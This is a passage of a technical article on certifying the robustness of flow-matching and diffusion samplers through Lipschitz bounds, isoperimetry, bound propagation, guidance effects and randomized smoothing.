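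For the narrow two-peaked target with s = 0.25, the root-mean-square of T′ over random starts is about 8, although T′ reaches 745. Using 8 as a Lipschitz constant with a tolerance of 0.1 would give a claimed radius of 0.0125, but a change of that size at the starting point 0 moves the sample by 0.42.

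## What no bounded derivative can allow

Every map that turns Gaussian noise into exactly the two-peaked target has a Lipschitz constant of at least 3.69. Someone who wants a stronger certificate could choose a map with a smaller constant and accept a slightly wrong distribution. Isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian noise, implies a minimum error for such a map. The argument holds for any map, including a trained network run with a finite number of solver steps.

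### Samples between two regions

Take a set of noise vectors with probability a and add every point within a distance δ of it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the enlarged set has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + δ),

with Φ again the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian number. A half-space attains this value, so no other set of the same probability grows more slowly.

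Now let T have Lipschitz constant K, and consider two regions of samples a distance r apart. T stretches distances by at most K, so the noise vectors that produce one region lie at least r/K from those that produce the other. If one region has probability a, the other has at most 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r/K). When both have probability a, this gives Φ⁻¹(a) ≤ −Φ⁻¹(a) − r/K, and therefore a ≤ Φ(−r/(2K)). The share of samples outside both regions is at least

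1 − 2Φ(−r/(2K)) = 2Φ(r/(2K)) − 1.

The bound is exact for the one-dimensional map that multiplies x₀ by K and clips the result to [−r/2, r/2]. For r = 2, the bound gives the following values.

| Lipschitz constant K | Smallest share between the regions | Certified radius for a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 8.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.80% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.0001 |

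A model with a strong certificate must therefore produce some in-between samples. For large K their share is about 0.8/K, so halving that share also halves the certified radius. If the samples are robot movements that pass an obstacle on the left or right, the in-between movements may hit it. Limiting these to one in a million requires a K of about 800,000.

More clusters make the trade-off worse. For n equally likely regions, each at least r from the others, we enlarge each region's set of noise vectors by r/(2K). The enlarged sets don't overlap, so none can have probability above 1/n on average, and the share outside all regions is at least

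1 − n·Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/n) − r/(2K)).

With r = 2 and K = 10, this share is 8% for two clusters and 29% for a thousand.

The number of coordinates does not appear in these formulas, but r usually grows with it. Suppose two equally likely groups of CIFAR-10-sized images lie 20 apart, a root-mean-square difference of 0.36 per coordinate. A model with K = 10 then has to place 68% of its samples outside both groups. Salmona and colleagues describe whether natural images form separated groups at all as an open problem. They suggest that faces may not, since simple generators produce good results on photographs of faces.

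A model can also produce few in-between samples by rarely sampling from one of the peaks. If one region receives only 1% of the samples, then with K = 10 and r = 2, only 0.7% must fall in the gap. Salmona and colleagues saw this when they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on data with two peaks. A GAN produces a sample in one pass through its generator network. When they constrained the generator's Lipschitz constant to stay below 1, the samples concentrated in one peak. As they relaxed the constraint, the generator began to produce both peaks, but training became less stable.

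### The price of a small error

The trade-off is milder than the constants for exact maps suggest. In the narrow-peaked example (s = 0.25), an exact map needs K = 745. If we limit the slope to 20, the map must give the valley a density of at least about 0.02, which exceeds the target's density between −0.32 and 0.32. Raising the density to 0.02 on that interval and reducing it slightly elsewhere changes the distribution by about 1% in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set.

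For a tolerance of 0.1, this small error increases the certified radius from 0.00013 to 0.005. A slightly inaccurate model can thus have a much stronger certificate than the exact flow, if its user can accept the extra samples in the valley.

If the target has no density in the gap, the error is above zero for every finite K. For two equally likely regions r apart, Salmona and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at least Φ(r/(2K)) − ½, which is half the minimum share of samples that land in the gap. For r = 2 and K = 10, this bound is 4%. Salmona and colleagues say their bounds are not tight, mainly because the bounds ignore the samples missing from the peaks. Counting those samples raises the bound to Φ(r/K) − ½, or 7.9%. The best split keeps half the samples in one region, and the other region then gets at most a share Φ(−r/K) of the samples.

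Their experiments compare the limit with models trained on a pair of Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres at −m and m, for several values of m. At m = 10, an exact map would need a Lipschitz constant of e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹. A variational autoencoder, another one-pass generator, filled much of the gap with samples. A GAN had a much larger Lipschitz constant and left the gap emptier, but it lost parts of the peaks. Both put about as few samples between −m/2 and m/2 as isoperimetry permits for their Lipschitz constants.

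A diffusion model separated the peaks although its score network had a relatively small Lipschitz constant. The probable reason, according to Salmona and colleagues, is that the sampler applies the network many times, so the complete sampling map can be much steeper than the network. Their theorem restricts the complete map, so it still applies to the model when the network's constant is small.

*On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) also proves lower bounds on the total variation distance for several difficult targets, when both the flow and its inverse have bounded Lipschitz constants. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) proves an older theorem that gives no rate but covers more kinds of target. It concerns the smallest M for which T and T⁻¹ are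 both M-Lipschitz. If no continuous map with a continuous inverse can turn the region that the noise occupies into the region that the data occupy, then M must tend to infinity as the model's distribution approaches the target. This applies to targets in separate pieces and to targets with holes, even if those are in one piece. The theorem does not determine whether T or T⁻¹ becomes steep, but for targets in separate pieces, isoperimetry shows that T does.

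### Heavy tails

The same inequality limits how often a model can produce extreme values. Let f be one coordinate of T(x₀), or any other function of the sample whose slope is at most 1. As a function of the noise, f has slope at most K. The noise vectors for which f is at most its median have probability at least ½. Enlarging that set by r/K gives a set of probability at least Φ(r/K), on which f exceeds its median by at most r. Hence

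P(f > median + r) ≤ Φ(−r/K).

The tails of T(x₀) are therefore at most as heavy as those of a Gaussian with standard deviation K, so T(x₀) is sub-Gaussian. Stéphanovitch uses this to justify requiring thin tails in his theorem, because without them no Lipschitz map from Gaussian noise to the target exists.

How quickly the derivative grows depends on the target. In one dimension, the quantile formula gives T′ exactly. The table compares the Laplace distribution, whose density is ½e^(−|x|), with the Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1/(π(1+x²)).

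| Starting noise | T′, Laplace target | T′, Cauchy target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 770 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 5.8 million |

Neither the Laplace nor the Cauchy target has a finite global constant. A program that discards starting points beyond 5 in either direction, which are fewer than one in a million, could still certify the Laplace sampler with K = 5.2, but the corresponding certificate for the Cauchy sampler would be useless.

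A model with a finite Lipschitz constant will underestimate the tail of a Cauchy target. With K = 10, at most three in ten million of the model's samples can exceed the median by 50, but about one in 160 Cauchy samples does. These extreme samples may matter most when modeling losses in an insurance portfolio. Pixel values don't raise this problem because they lie in a fixed range.

### Data on a surface

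Data may also lie only on a thin surface within the space of all possible samples. Researchers commonly assume this about natural images, because an image has far more pixels than ways it can plausibly vary.

When the data lie on a straight line in the plane, the exact flow contracts distances perpendicular to the line, just as it contracts all distances when the data are a single point. The inverse map therefore stretches these perpendicular distances without limit as t approaches 1. At t = 1 the inverse no longer exists, because many noise vectors map to the same sample. The forward map does not have this problem. Stéphanovitch points out that the one-sided constant can stay bounded while the flow contracts onto a flat surface.

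Using a different flow does not help the inverse map. Suppose that T⁻¹ is M-Lipschitz and that T puts at least half of its samples within ε of the unit circle. These samples lie in a ring of area 4πε. T⁻¹ magnifies areas by at most M², and the noise density in the plane never exceeds 1/(2π), so the ring receives at most 2M²ε of the probability. Therefore

M ≥ 1/(2√ε),

which is at least 50 for ε = 0.0001. The closer the samples come to the circle, the more an error in a sample can change the noise that we recover from it.

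Data on a curved surface can also make the forward map steep. Stéphanovitch computes the field for data spread evenly over the unit sphere. Near the sphere, the field contracts strongly in the radial direction, and the rate at which it separates points along the sphere has a finite integral. But at the centre, the separation rate grows like 1/(d(1−t²)²), so the one-sided Grönwall bound is infinite. He argues that this worst case has little bearing on sampling, because hardly any paths pass through the centre near the end of the flow, and proposes measuring stability only in a thin shell around the surface.

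By symmetry, the sampling map is T(x₀) = x₀/‖x₀‖. It multiplies small displacements perpendicular to x₀ by 1/‖x₀‖ and jumps at the centre, so the infinite bound is correct. In the plane, one starting point in 200 lies within 0.1 of the centre, where the stretching factor exceeds 10. With 3,072 coordinates, nearly every starting point is about 55 from the centre, where the factor is only 0.018. Stéphanovitch's proposal would describe those typical points well, but it cannot provide a global certificate for this map.

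The forward derivative can stay bounded even when the data has a hole. For the uniform distribution on the unit circle, we can send x₀ to the point at angle 2πΦ(x₀₁), where x₀₁ is the first coordinate of the noise. This map produces the distribution exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of 2.51. However, it is not invertible, and it sends noise from opposite tails to nearby points on either side of angle 0.

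### The exact flow onto a finite training set

The network never sees the data distribution itself. It trains on n points y₁, …, yₙ, and the field that minimises the training loss exactly is the exact field for those points,

v(x,t) = (Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ − x)/(1−t),

where the weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − tyᵢ‖²/(2(1−t)²)).

*Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (Lim, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives such a field for forecasting, where the flow moves one observed state of a system to the next. The field is a weighted average of the steps in the training data, plus a correction that depends on the chosen path. As the noise along the path shrinks, the nearest recorded step receives all the weight, and the field replays it. This always happens by the end of a flow that starts from pure noise, because the width of the noise is 1−t, which falls to zero.

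Almost every path therefore ends at a training point. Once a path is close enough to yᵢ that wᵢ is nearly 1, the field is almost that of a single data point, which makes neighbouring paths meet at t = 1. The sampling map is thus constant on each of n basins of noise, one per training point, each with probability 1/n. Its derivative is zero inside each basin, and its output jumps at the boundaries between them.

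With two training points at −1 and +1, the boundary is at zero and T(x₀) is the sign of x₀. If we stop the flow early, we can see the jump develop. The formula for two peaks, with s = 0, gives the stretching at zero as

(1−t)·exp(t²/(2(1−t)²)),

which is already 4 × 10¹⁶ at t = 0.9. At the noise value 0.67, the stretching at the same time is 0.16.

Isoperimetry also bounds the distance from a typical start to such a jump. The share of noise more than δ from every boundary is at most n·Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/n) − δ). If each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has its own basin, at least 90% of the starting noise lies within 0.5 of a boundary, and at least 99% within 1. An attacker can therefore turn almost any sample into a different training image by changing the noise by about 2% of its length, even though the measured Jacobian is zero at nearly all of these starts.

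A small measured Jacobian can therefore mean that the model has memorized its training set, but data that vary little in some direction also produce a small singular value. A small Jacobian and a global bound on the second derivative would together rule out nearby jumps, but the memorizing flow has no such bound.

Lim and colleagues blur the training points by keeping the width of the noise above a chosen minimum. They prove that the field's Lipschitz constant grows at most like the inverse fourth power of the width. A smaller minimum matches the recorded states more closely but makes the equation harder to solve numerically. In a flow from noise to data, blurring helps the sampling map only if the blur is comparable to the distance between the points. Blurring the points −1 and +1 with standard deviation 0.25 gives the narrow-peaked target, with K = 745. With standard deviation 0.1, K is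 still 5 × 10²⁰.

### Every density, but no single constant

These limits appear to conflict with a recent theorem. Schönlieb and Iske (2026) prove in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* that invertible maps with finite Lipschitz constants in both directions can approximate every probability density arbitrarily closely in L¹ distance. This distance is the integral of the absolute difference between two densities, which is twice their total variation distance.

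The proof first replaces the target with a nearby density, made by blurring a distribution of bounded extent with a little Gaussian noise. For such a density, the posterior covariance formula bounds the derivative of the score at all times, including when no diffusion noise remains. Solving the probability-flow equation over a finite time then gives a map with finite Lipschitz constants in both directions. If the diffusion runs long enough, its end distribution is nearly Gaussian. Starting the reversed flow from an exact Gaussian instead adds only a small error, because an invertible map preserves the L¹ distance between densities.

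Each approximation has finite constants, but these may grow without limit as the approximation improves, and for some targets they must. For example, data spread evenly over the intervals from −1 to −½ and from ½ to 1 have a gap of length 1. By the improved total variation bound, K must then be at least 80 for an L¹ error of 0.01 and at least 800 for an error of 0.001. The theorem also covers heavy-tailed targets, because leaving out the rarest samples adds little L¹ error. It establishes that invertible Lipschitz maps can approximate any density if their constants are unrestricted, but it does not guarantee this for a K fixed in advance.

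Schönlieb and Iske illustrate this with invertible residual networks, which are chains of blocks of the form x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit. They used 100 blocks for two-dimensional targets. The table lists the L¹ error for three of their limits and for a diffusion model with no such limit.

| Limit on each block | Separated squares | Ring-shaped Gaussian mixture | Two moons | Concentric rings |
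|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 0.881 | 0.376 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.069 |
| 0.95 | 0.172 | 0.044 | 0.145 | 0.044 |
| Diffusion model, no limit | 0.159 | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.061 |

Relaxing the limit helped with most targets, and the separated squares remained the hardest. The middle setting did best on the two moons, but only one network was trained per setting, so this could be chance. On the concentric rings, even the loosest setting left a small gap in every ring, much like the seam in the map onto the circle.

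The errors at the tightest limit are larger than isoperimetry requires. A hundred blocks with a limit of 0.1 could together stretch distances from noise to data by a factor of up to 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. Reaching that factor would require every block to stretch the same displacement as much as it can, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a trained network.

Schönlieb and Iske also extend the theorem to learned scores, but they must assume that the learned deterministic and stochastic samplers produce the same distribution at every time. They call this assumption restrictive, and an imperfectly trained network will not generally satisfy it.

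### Ways round the limit

All these bounds concern the derivative with respect to Gaussian starting noise. They set no minimum sensitivity to a prompt or camera image, since a model's output could be independent of these inputs. To avoid the minimum sensitivity to starting noise, one can change the noise distribution, add further random inputs or discard some of the samples.

Vérine and colleagues suggest starting from a more complex distribution. If the noise already has two peaks that match those of the data, the identity map suffices, with K = 1. The certificate η/K holds for any starting distribution, but what it covers depends on how the program samples from that distribution. If a coin toss chooses the peak, the certificate covers only the continuous part of the input, because no small perturbation can change the result of the toss. If a second network produces the two-peaked distribution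 from Gaussian noise, the final output is again the image of a Gaussian under a Lipschitz map, and the steep stretch has moved into that network.

Heavy-tailed noise can remove the obstruction in the tails. For example, the identity maps Cauchy noise to a Cauchy target. Heavy tails hardly help with gaps, however. For r = 2 and K = 10 on the line, they reduce the smallest possible share of probability in the gap only from 8.0% to 6.3%. The tails of the noise and the data also have to match fairly closely. If the noise has much heavier tails than the data, the map must compress them, and the derivative of T⁻¹ becomes unbounded.

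Cornish and colleagues add a latent variable u. Their model draws the usual noise z, draws u from a Gaussian whose mean and covariance depend on z, and outputs F(z;u), where F(·;u) is invertible for each fixed u. This lets u redirect samples that a single invertible map would leave in a gap. In their experiments, a 10-layer network of this kind outperformed a 100-layer one without u. Computing a sample's density now requires integrating over u, so they train on a lower bound for the density.

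A Lipschitz bound on F(·;u) certifies changes in z only when u is fixed. But u depends on z, so repeating the calculation with the same random numbers and a different z will generally give a different u. If u is written in terms of independent Gaussian numbers, the whole model becomes a map from a longer Gaussian vector to a sample. The isoperimetric bound is the same for Gaussian noise of any dimension, so if K bounds the Lipschitz constant of this complete map, the in-between share is at least as large as before. A small constant in z alone therefore implies a large constant in the other random numbers or in the way u depends on z.

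The same reasoning applies to a diffusion sampler that adds noise at each step. Salmona and colleagues write a sampler with N steps as a map of d(N+1) Gaussian numbers. With the added noise fixed, two different starting points can end very close together, which allows a strong certificate for the starting noise. The added noise must then determine which peak the sample reaches. The certificate is therefore enough if an attacker can change only the starting noise, but not if the attacker can change all the noise.

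Another option is to keep the map and reject some of its samples. Tanielian and colleagues (2020), cited by Salmona and colleagues, discard samples where the generator's Jacobian is large. In the narrow-peaked example, rejecting every start within 0.029 of zero removes the 2.3% of samples that fall between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest derivative among the remaining starts is 3.69, down from 745. For a tolerance of 0.1, the certified radius at the centre of a peak rises from 0.00013 to 0.027. The guarantee holds only for changes that do not reach the rejected interval, because two accepted starts on opposite sides of it can be 0.06 apart and still produce samples 1 apart.

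## Certificates computed for a trained network

The limits in the previous section apply to every sampling map, including a trained one, but the theorems that give upper bounds on the stretching concern only the exact field. A small training loss does not extend them to the learned field, because two fields can be close and still have very different derivatives, like the ripple example in the section on higher derivatives.

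### Small errors with large derivatives

Suppose training on the two-peaked example, with s = 0.5, produces the exact field plus a larger and finer ripple, 0.01·sin(1000x). The ripple adds 0.00005 to the loss but changes ∂v/∂x by up to 10. Noise that starts at 0 still stays there, but the relative rate at which nearby paths separate from it rises by 10 at every moment. The stretching at 0 grows from 3.69 to 3.69·e¹⁰, or about 81,000. For a tolerance of 0.1, the certified radius falls from 0.027 to about 0.000001.

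The learned field's samples stay close to the exact ones. Let e be the largest difference between the two fields at any position, and let r be the distance between the exact and learned paths from the same start. The one-sided argument gives dr/dt ≤ λ(t)r + e, with λ taken from the exact field. For e = 0.01, r is at most 0.034 at t = 1. Two learned samples are then at most 0.068 further apart than the exact ones, and changing the input by up to 0.0088 changes the output by at most 0.1. This would be a workable certificate for a trained network if we knew e, but training only estimates an average error, and the exact field is unknown for real data.

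A different error with a similarly small loss can ruin the samples. Suppose a strip one millionth wide moves from −3 to +3 during the flow, and the learned velocity is 6 inside the strip and exact outside it. Every point that enters the strip moves with it, so nearly all samples end near 3. This error adds less than 0.0001 to the loss because training points almost never fall inside the strip.

Benton, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2023), in *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods*, rule out such cases by assuming that the learned field is Lipschitz. If its constant is L̂(t) and its root-mean-square error is ε, they prove that the Wasserstein distance between the model's samples and the data is at most

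ε·exp(∫₀¹ L̂(t)dt).

For the ripple, this bound is about 1,200, although no sample moves by more than 0.034. One could use the exact field's constant instead, but would then have to measure the error along the learned paths. Benton and colleagues don't use that constant because training measures the error at points drawn from the exact process.

Stéphanovitch replaces L̂ with the learned field's one-sided constant λ̂, which gives a smaller bound. To control λ̂, he assumes that the learned field is as regular as the exact one, up to a constant factor A, at all positions and times. This assumption also limits the learned velocity to A times the exact velocity. For a single Gaussian with s = 0.5, the exact field is zero everywhere at t = 0.8, so the learned field would have to be zero there too. A trained network is unlikely to satisfy this exactly. The error formula requires only a bound on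 the integral of λ̂.

Checking even that weaker condition requires a proven upper bound on λ̂, which Jacobians measured at sampled points cannot provide. Stéphanovitch describes the regularity of trained fields as an open empirical question and thinks training probably produces some regularity by itself.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

The cheapest proven bound for a given network comes from the chain rule. A simple network alternates matrices W₁, …, Wₖ with activation functions, which act on each number separately. If no activation has a slope above a, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most

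a^(k−1)·‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖⋯‖Wₖ‖.

This requires one norm per matrix and holds for all inputs, so it is feasible for very large networks of this type.

*Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) computes the bound for five flow-matching networks that plan how drones should cover an area. The data are two-dimensional, and each network has five matrices. The field's constant, estimated from sampled Jacobians, is between 2 and 4 for all five networks. The table compares the proven constants with the largest stretching of the sampling map found at 2,048 starting points.

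| Network | Proven constant of the field | Resulting bound on the map | Largest measured stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 116 | 3 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.7 |
| Two-level density | 40 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.0 |
| Mixture, separate run | 105 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 3.8 |
| Penalty for entering a no-fly zone | 75 | 5 × 10³² | 2.4 |
| Same, with acceleration penalty | 33 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 |

The paper calls the resulting error certificate "operationally useless". The measured values are only lower estimates of the true constants, but the constants are probably much closer to the measured values than to the bounds.

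The product of the matrices' norms is a loose bound mainly because it assumes that the direction each matrix stretches most is also the one the next matrix stretches most. If one matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next does the reverse, together they leave every point unchanged, yet the product of their norms is 100. Semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimisation problem, can account for how consecutive layers interact, but they take much more computation to solve.

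The bound on the map is the exponential of the field's Lipschitz constant, so a loose estimate of that constant makes the bound extremely large. Even a tight bound of 3 on the field would allow the map to stretch distances by a factor of about 20, well above the measured values.

### Following a whole set of inputs

A second family of methods follows a set of inputs through the network. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes the aim of formal verification as proving mathematically that every output for a given set of inputs meets a specification. For a sampler, the set could be a small box around one noise vector, and the specification could be that all outputs stay within a tolerance. Unlike a global Lipschitz constant, this check does not depend on how steeply the output changes for noise vectors outside the box.

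Interval bound propagation gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit and computes the next layer's limits from them. It is fast, but it ignores how the quantities it combines depend on each other. For example, one Euler step of length 0.5 in the field v = −x maps x to x − 0.5x. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic adds the ranges [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] to get [−1.5, 1.5], although the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Over many small steps in v = −ρx, the width of the computed interval is multiplied by nearly e^ρ, while the true width is multiplied by nearly e^−ρ. The ordinary Grönwall bound overestimates in the same way.

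Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the previous layer. Substituting these functions back to the input combines x and −0.5x into 0.5x, which preserves the contraction. The remaining error comes from the activations. ReLU, a common activation, returns z for positive z and zero otherwise. If z lies between −1 and 1, the tightest linear upper bound on ReLU is (z+1)/2, which is 0.5 too high at z = 0. Smaller input boxes reduce this error, but halving a box along each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

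Reachability analysis computes a set that contains all the states a system can reach. A common choice is the zonotope, the set of points c + Σ εᵢgᵢ with every εᵢ between −1 and 1. Because the coordinates share the same εᵢ, the zonotope preserves information about which errors move together. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) adds binary variables, which can represent the two branches of a ReLU exactly. The method has a tuning parameter for making the set simpler but less exact, and it computes the interval bounds for each layer by linear relaxation.

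The main difficulty for flow models is that the sampler feeds each result back into the same network. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) tests such repetition on networks that predict the next state of a system. With three layers, the enclosure's size measure grew from 1.3 to 4.3 over 33 steps. With eight layers, its median exceeded a million after 11 steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30, and the propagation failed in 26 of 60 runs. These were not flow models, but a 30-step sampler applies its network just as many times, and image models use far deeper networks. *Out of the Shadows* attributes poor scaling in a single pass to the same cause, an enclosure error that grows as the set passes through more nonlinear functions.

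Adaptive solvers choose the length of each step from the current state, so two inputs from the same box can take different sequences of steps, and a proof has to cover all of them. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) introduces a class of solvers that keeps the efficiency of adaptive steps but makes the possible sequences tractable to verify. Its framework, GAINS, propagates linear bounds through the solver. A sampler with a fixed number of equal steps avoids this problem because every input goes through the same steps, so the sampler can be treated as one long network.

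### Bounding the one-sided constant

A product of norms is never negative, so it cannot detect contraction. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, λ̂ can be bounded directly. The Jacobian is W₂SW₁, where S is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between 0 and 1. The largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part is a convex function of these slopes, so it reaches its maximum at some combination of slopes equal to 0 or 1. There are about a million combinations to check with 20 hidden units, but 1,000 units require a relaxation, which gives a larger but still valid bound. On a small box of inputs, interval bounds show that many units are always on or always off, which reduces the number of combinations.

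A cheaper method uses the form of the flow-matching field. If the network predicts the finished sample D̂(x,t), the velocity is (D̂ − x)/(1−t). When D̂ has Lipschitz constant L_D(t), we get

λ̂(t) ≤ (L_D(t) − 1)/(1−t).

The ordinary Lipschitz constant of the same field is bounded only by (L_D(t) + 1)/(1−t). If L_D is 1.5 throughout and the flow stops at t = 0.99, the one-sided bound limits the Lipschitz constant of the flow map to 10, while the ordinary bound limits it to 100,000.

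The bound on D̂ has to change with time to be tight. In the two-peaked example, the slope of the exact prediction D reaches 2.25 about two thirds of the way through and approaches 1 near the end. A certificate that used 2.25 throughout would guarantee only that the map stretches distances by at most a factor of 316 by t = 0.99, while the true factor is below 4. Product bounds for deep networks usually exceed 2.25 by a large margin, so this formula mainly helps networks whose layers have small norms by design.

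### Attention

Many large flow models are transformers, which represent an image as a list of vectors called tokens. Dot-product attention computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each token i, then replaces the token with a weighted average of all the values, where the weight on vⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ). Differentiating this average with respect to qᵢ gives the covariance of the values and keys under the weights, by the same calculation that gave the posterior covariance. This covariance is unbounded if the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart.

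Three one-dimensional tokens are enough to show that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Let the query, key and value all equal the token itself, and place the tokens at 0, r and −r. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is (2r² + 1)/3, which is 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100, and grows without bound as r increases. Without a global Lipschitz constant for this layer, neither the layer-norm product nor the Grönwall bound can be computed.

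If all tokens lie within a distance R of the origin, the covariance is at most proportional to R², and a local bound exists. Transformers usually rescale their tokens before attention, which limits R. A token with 1,024 coordinates and a root-mean-square value of 1 has R² = 1,024, so the local constant can still be large, depending on the weight matrices. The rescaling step can also magnify changes. If it divides by the square root of the mean square plus 10⁻⁶, it magnifies changes near a zero token by a factor of 1,000. The constants multiply over the blocks, so 28 blocks with a constant of 100 each give 10⁵⁶ for the field, and the bound for the flow grows exponentially with that constant. A local certificate must also prove that every path from the input set stays in the region where the bound holds.

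Another option is to change the attention layer so that it scores two tokens by −(xᵢ − xⱼ)² instead of their product, which gives distant tokens almost no weight. In the three-token example, the derivative then stays below 1.7 for every r. This kind of attention is globally Lipschitz only if queries and keys share weights, and even then the bound grows slowly with the number of tokens. This does not certify an existing model, because the changed network has to be trained.

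### The sampler that actually runs

A certificate for a deployed model has to cover the finite steps of its solver. An Euler step maps x to x + h·v(x,t), so its Jacobian is I + h∇v. Let ℓ be the field's one-sided constant and L its ordinary constant. For any unit vector u,

‖(I + h∇v)u‖² = 1 + 2h·uᵀ∇v u + h²‖∇v u‖² ≤ 1 + 2hℓ + h²L².

One step therefore stretches distances by at most √(1 + 2hℓ + h²L²), and the product over all steps bounds the whole map. The 2hℓ term accounts for contraction by lowering the bound when ℓ is negative, and the h²L² term accounts for the overshoot that finite steps can cause. If ℓ is negative, the bound guarantees contraction only when h is below −2ℓ/L².

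If ∇v is symmetric, as it is for the exact field, the factor is at most the larger of 1 + hℓ and hL − 1. The table shows the bounds for ℓ = 1 and L = 20 with equal steps.

| Steps | From L alone, (1 + hL)^N | From ℓ and L | From ℓ and L, symmetric ∇v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,296 | 702 | 256 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 1,668 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 83 million | 18.4 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | 400 million | 3.3 | 2.72 |

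The exact solution stretches distances by a factor of at most e (about 2.72). The certificate for a general learned field comes close to this value only after hundreds of steps, but 20 steps are enough if the field's Jacobian is symmetric. Training does not enforce this symmetry, but it is guaranteed if the network outputs a single number and the velocity is the gradient of that number with respect to the input.

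### Classifier-free guidance

Text-to-image samplers usually strengthen the effect of the prompt with classifier-free guidance. At each step, they evaluate the network with and without the prompt and extrapolate from the unprompted velocity v_u through the prompted velocity v_c:

v_g = v_u + w(v_c − v_u).

In the guided field v_g = (1 − w)v_u + w v_c, the coefficient of v_u is negative when the guidance weight w is above 1. If v_u and v_c both have ordinary Lipschitz constant L, the constant for v_g can be as large as (2w − 1)L, or 14L for w = 7.5. The negative coefficient turns contraction in v_u into expansion, so a one-sided bound for v_g needs a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of v_u's Jacobian. Only v_c depends on the prompt c, so guidance multiplies the direct sensitivity ∂v/∂c by w.

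The actual effect on the sampling map can go either way. Suppose the unprompted model has the two peaks at ±1, with s = 0.5, and the prompt selects the right-hand one. By the formulas for exact fields,

∂v_g/∂x = a(t) − (w−1)·[t(1−t)/σₜ⁴]·sech²(tx/σₜ²).

This never exceeds a(t), which integrates to log s. The guided map therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 for every w ≥ 1, compared with 3.69 for the unprompted map.

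Now suppose that 99% of the data lie in a peak at 0 and 1% in two equal peaks at ±1, all with s = 0.5, and that the prompt selects the outer pair. Near x = 0, the unprompted field hardly separates points, so subtracting it removes little of the expansion that w has amplified. For w = 7.5, the guided map stretches distances at 0 by a factor of about 1.5 million, compared with 3.69 for the prompted map without guidance. When a prompt leaves two alternatives open, guidance can therefore make the choice between them far more sensitive to the starting noise.

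Finite steps can also reverse the conclusion of the first example. At x = 0 and t = 0.75, the guided slope for w = 7.5 is about −30. The exact flow contracts there, but the last of four Euler steps multiplies small differences by 1 − 0.25·30, or about −6.5. A worst-case certificate has to include this factor, even though a path reaching that point would have to start about 26 standard deviations from zero and would practically never occur.

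### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no derivatives of the network. Choose a yes/no property of the finished sample, for example whether a planned movement avoids an obstacle. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input x, run the sampler, and let p(x) be the probability of "yes". The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality from the previous section implies that moving x by δ changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The probability therefore stays above one half for every change smaller than

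σ·Φ⁻¹(p(x)).

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, this radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The proof makes no assumptions about the sampler's internals, so it covers attention, guidance and finite steps, even if the sampling map is discontinuous.

In the narrow-peaked example with s = 0.25, a sample that starts at the noise value 0.67 is positive. After noise is added to the start, the sample is positive exactly when the noisy start is positive, so p = Φ(0.67/0.25). The certified radius for the sample's sign is therefore 0.67, the full distance to the valley. The global constant K = 745 certifies a radius of only 1/745, or about 0.0013. Smoothing still certifies 0.67 if the peaks shrink to single points and K becomes infinite.

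The guarantee from smoothing applies to the majority answer over many noisy runs. With p = 0.9, one noisy run in ten fails even at the original input, and the run without added noise may fail too. The majority vote answers the yes/no question but does not supply a robot movement or an image. The noise is also much larger than the input change that smoothing certifies. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14, while the certified radius is 0.32. A property such as "every pixel is nearly unchanged" would rarely hold under that much noise, so smoothing suits coarser properties.

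The probability p also has to be estimated by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 runs return "yes", a lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.32 to 0.28. Even 1,000 identical answers only justify p ≥ 0.993, or a radius of 0.62. Each certificate takes a thousand runs of the sampler and has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a risk that a correct derivative bound doesn't have.

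The rule can also certify a number computed from the sample, such as the clearance from an obstacle. Applying it at every threshold shows that an input change of length σ keeps the number's median under the added noise between the original 16th and 84th percentiles. The width of this range depends on how much the number varies under that noise.

### Which flow models have certificates

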